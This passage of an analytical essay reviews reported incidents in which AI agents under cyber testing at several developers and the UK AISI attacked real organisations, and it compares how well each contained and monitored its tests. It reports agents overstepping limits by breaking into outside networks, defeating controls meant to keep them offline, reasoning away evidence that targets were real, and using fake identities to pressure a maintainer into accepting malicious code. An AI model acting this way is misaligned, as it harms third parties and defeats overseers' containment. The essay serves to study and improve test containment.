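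When the three models saw signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Claude Mythos 5 talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blames both poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness.

OpenAI's incident with Irregular also involved a shared name. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that internet access was meant to make the results realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

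Unnamed sources quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* say that the model in Meta's case was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. Willison (2026) reports that Google confirmed the three Gemini cases.

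These cases are evidence about real networks as well as about containment. Claude used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic initially reached had noticed. This fits the NCSC's view that many UK companies are less well protected than Zero Energy. But in the third incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Even if only one internet-facing system in 5,000 were open to a basic attack, an attacker that tried 9,000 would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9998⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83). Finding the weakest of thousands of targets is a very different problem from breaking into the network a model is given on a range.

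### Whether the government contained its tests better

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows that being part of a government doesn't prevent such accidents. It covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without permission. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two with its cyber classifiers switched off. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

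None of the agents broke out of AISI's isolated environment. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and it hadn't told them to keep away from real targets. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI admits it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved.

AISI's rate of 10 runs out of 122 is about 2,000 times Anthropic's 6 out of 141,006, but the two rates aren't comparable enough to show that the government did that much worse. AISI counted attempts, most of them unsuccessful, while Anthropic counted break-ins. AISI's runs also all involved the same hard challenge and had internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's were presumably sealed properly. AISI's 10 runs weren't independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

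AISI was the quickest to notice. Its security team spotted unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of the 19 actions, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic found its first incident about three months after it happened. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June about its agents' behaviour in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed cyber tests two days later. It didn't link the Hugging Face break-in to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

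This is only a small point in AISI's favour, because the alert came from general monitoring of the kind that companies also use, and a quieter agent might not have triggered it. AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself, and neither did Anthropic in the runs that went wrong.

Counting each developer as a separate failure also makes the companies' record look worse than it is. Irregular was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google and in one of OpenAI's two, so a few mistakes in how one contractor and its clients set up tests may explain most of them. According to PBS, Irregular said that dealing with these risks "will require closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and they defeated its controls. There is no public case of a government range containing agents that made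 a similar attempt.

The intrusions stemmed more from how people set up the tests than from who owned them. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, and in two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude searched elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its fictional target. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a task is solvable, seal the network by default, state the limits as instructions and monitor each run as it happens. AISI has announced similar changes. Neither set of rules requires a government's powers, though they may not be enough for much stronger models. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

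### Unreported cases and missing failures

All these incidents are public because somebody noticed them and chose to publish. Most of the disclosures came within a few weeks of OpenAI's, which probably reflects a sudden search for incidents more than a sudden change in the models. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of AI agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. A classified programme might never announce an accident, so the absence of reports from the US benchmarking process isn't evidence that its containment works.

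The number of failures is mostly unknown too. Anthropic says that GTG-1002 had roughly 30 targets, but not how many attempts it made on each, and Anthropic may have missed some successes. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attacks by its agents without counting them. Five known break-ins could come from ten attempts or ten thousand, so a range builder can't use them to check a predicted success rate without knowing the number of attempts. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 is a rare published total, but it counts runs that could have reached the internet, not attempted attacks.

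It is unclear whether public cases overstate or understate how capable AI intruders are. Failed attacks leave less to report, which makes the intruders look more successful than they are. But victims may miss the most skilful intrusions, as two victims missed Claude's fairly basic ones.

The victims' networks also differ from those at the centre of the argument about governments. Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload, which gives attackers an opening that a sealed military network doesn't have. GTG-1002 attacked chemical manufacturers, but Anthropic doesn't report that the group reached the controls of a plant. Anthropic does report that it gained access to government agencies, but doesn't say whether the systems were classified or ordinary office computers. Even if tests on a range correctly predicted all these incidents, they could still be wrong about a power station or an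 intelligence agency.

For company networks, the victims could provide a much better check. Hugging Face has a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and knows how its clusters were arranged at the time. It could rebuild the affected part as a range, with invented data, and let several models attack it many times. Testers could then count both failed and successful runs, and see whether the models that do best on existing ranges also do best on a copy of a network that an AI system broke into.
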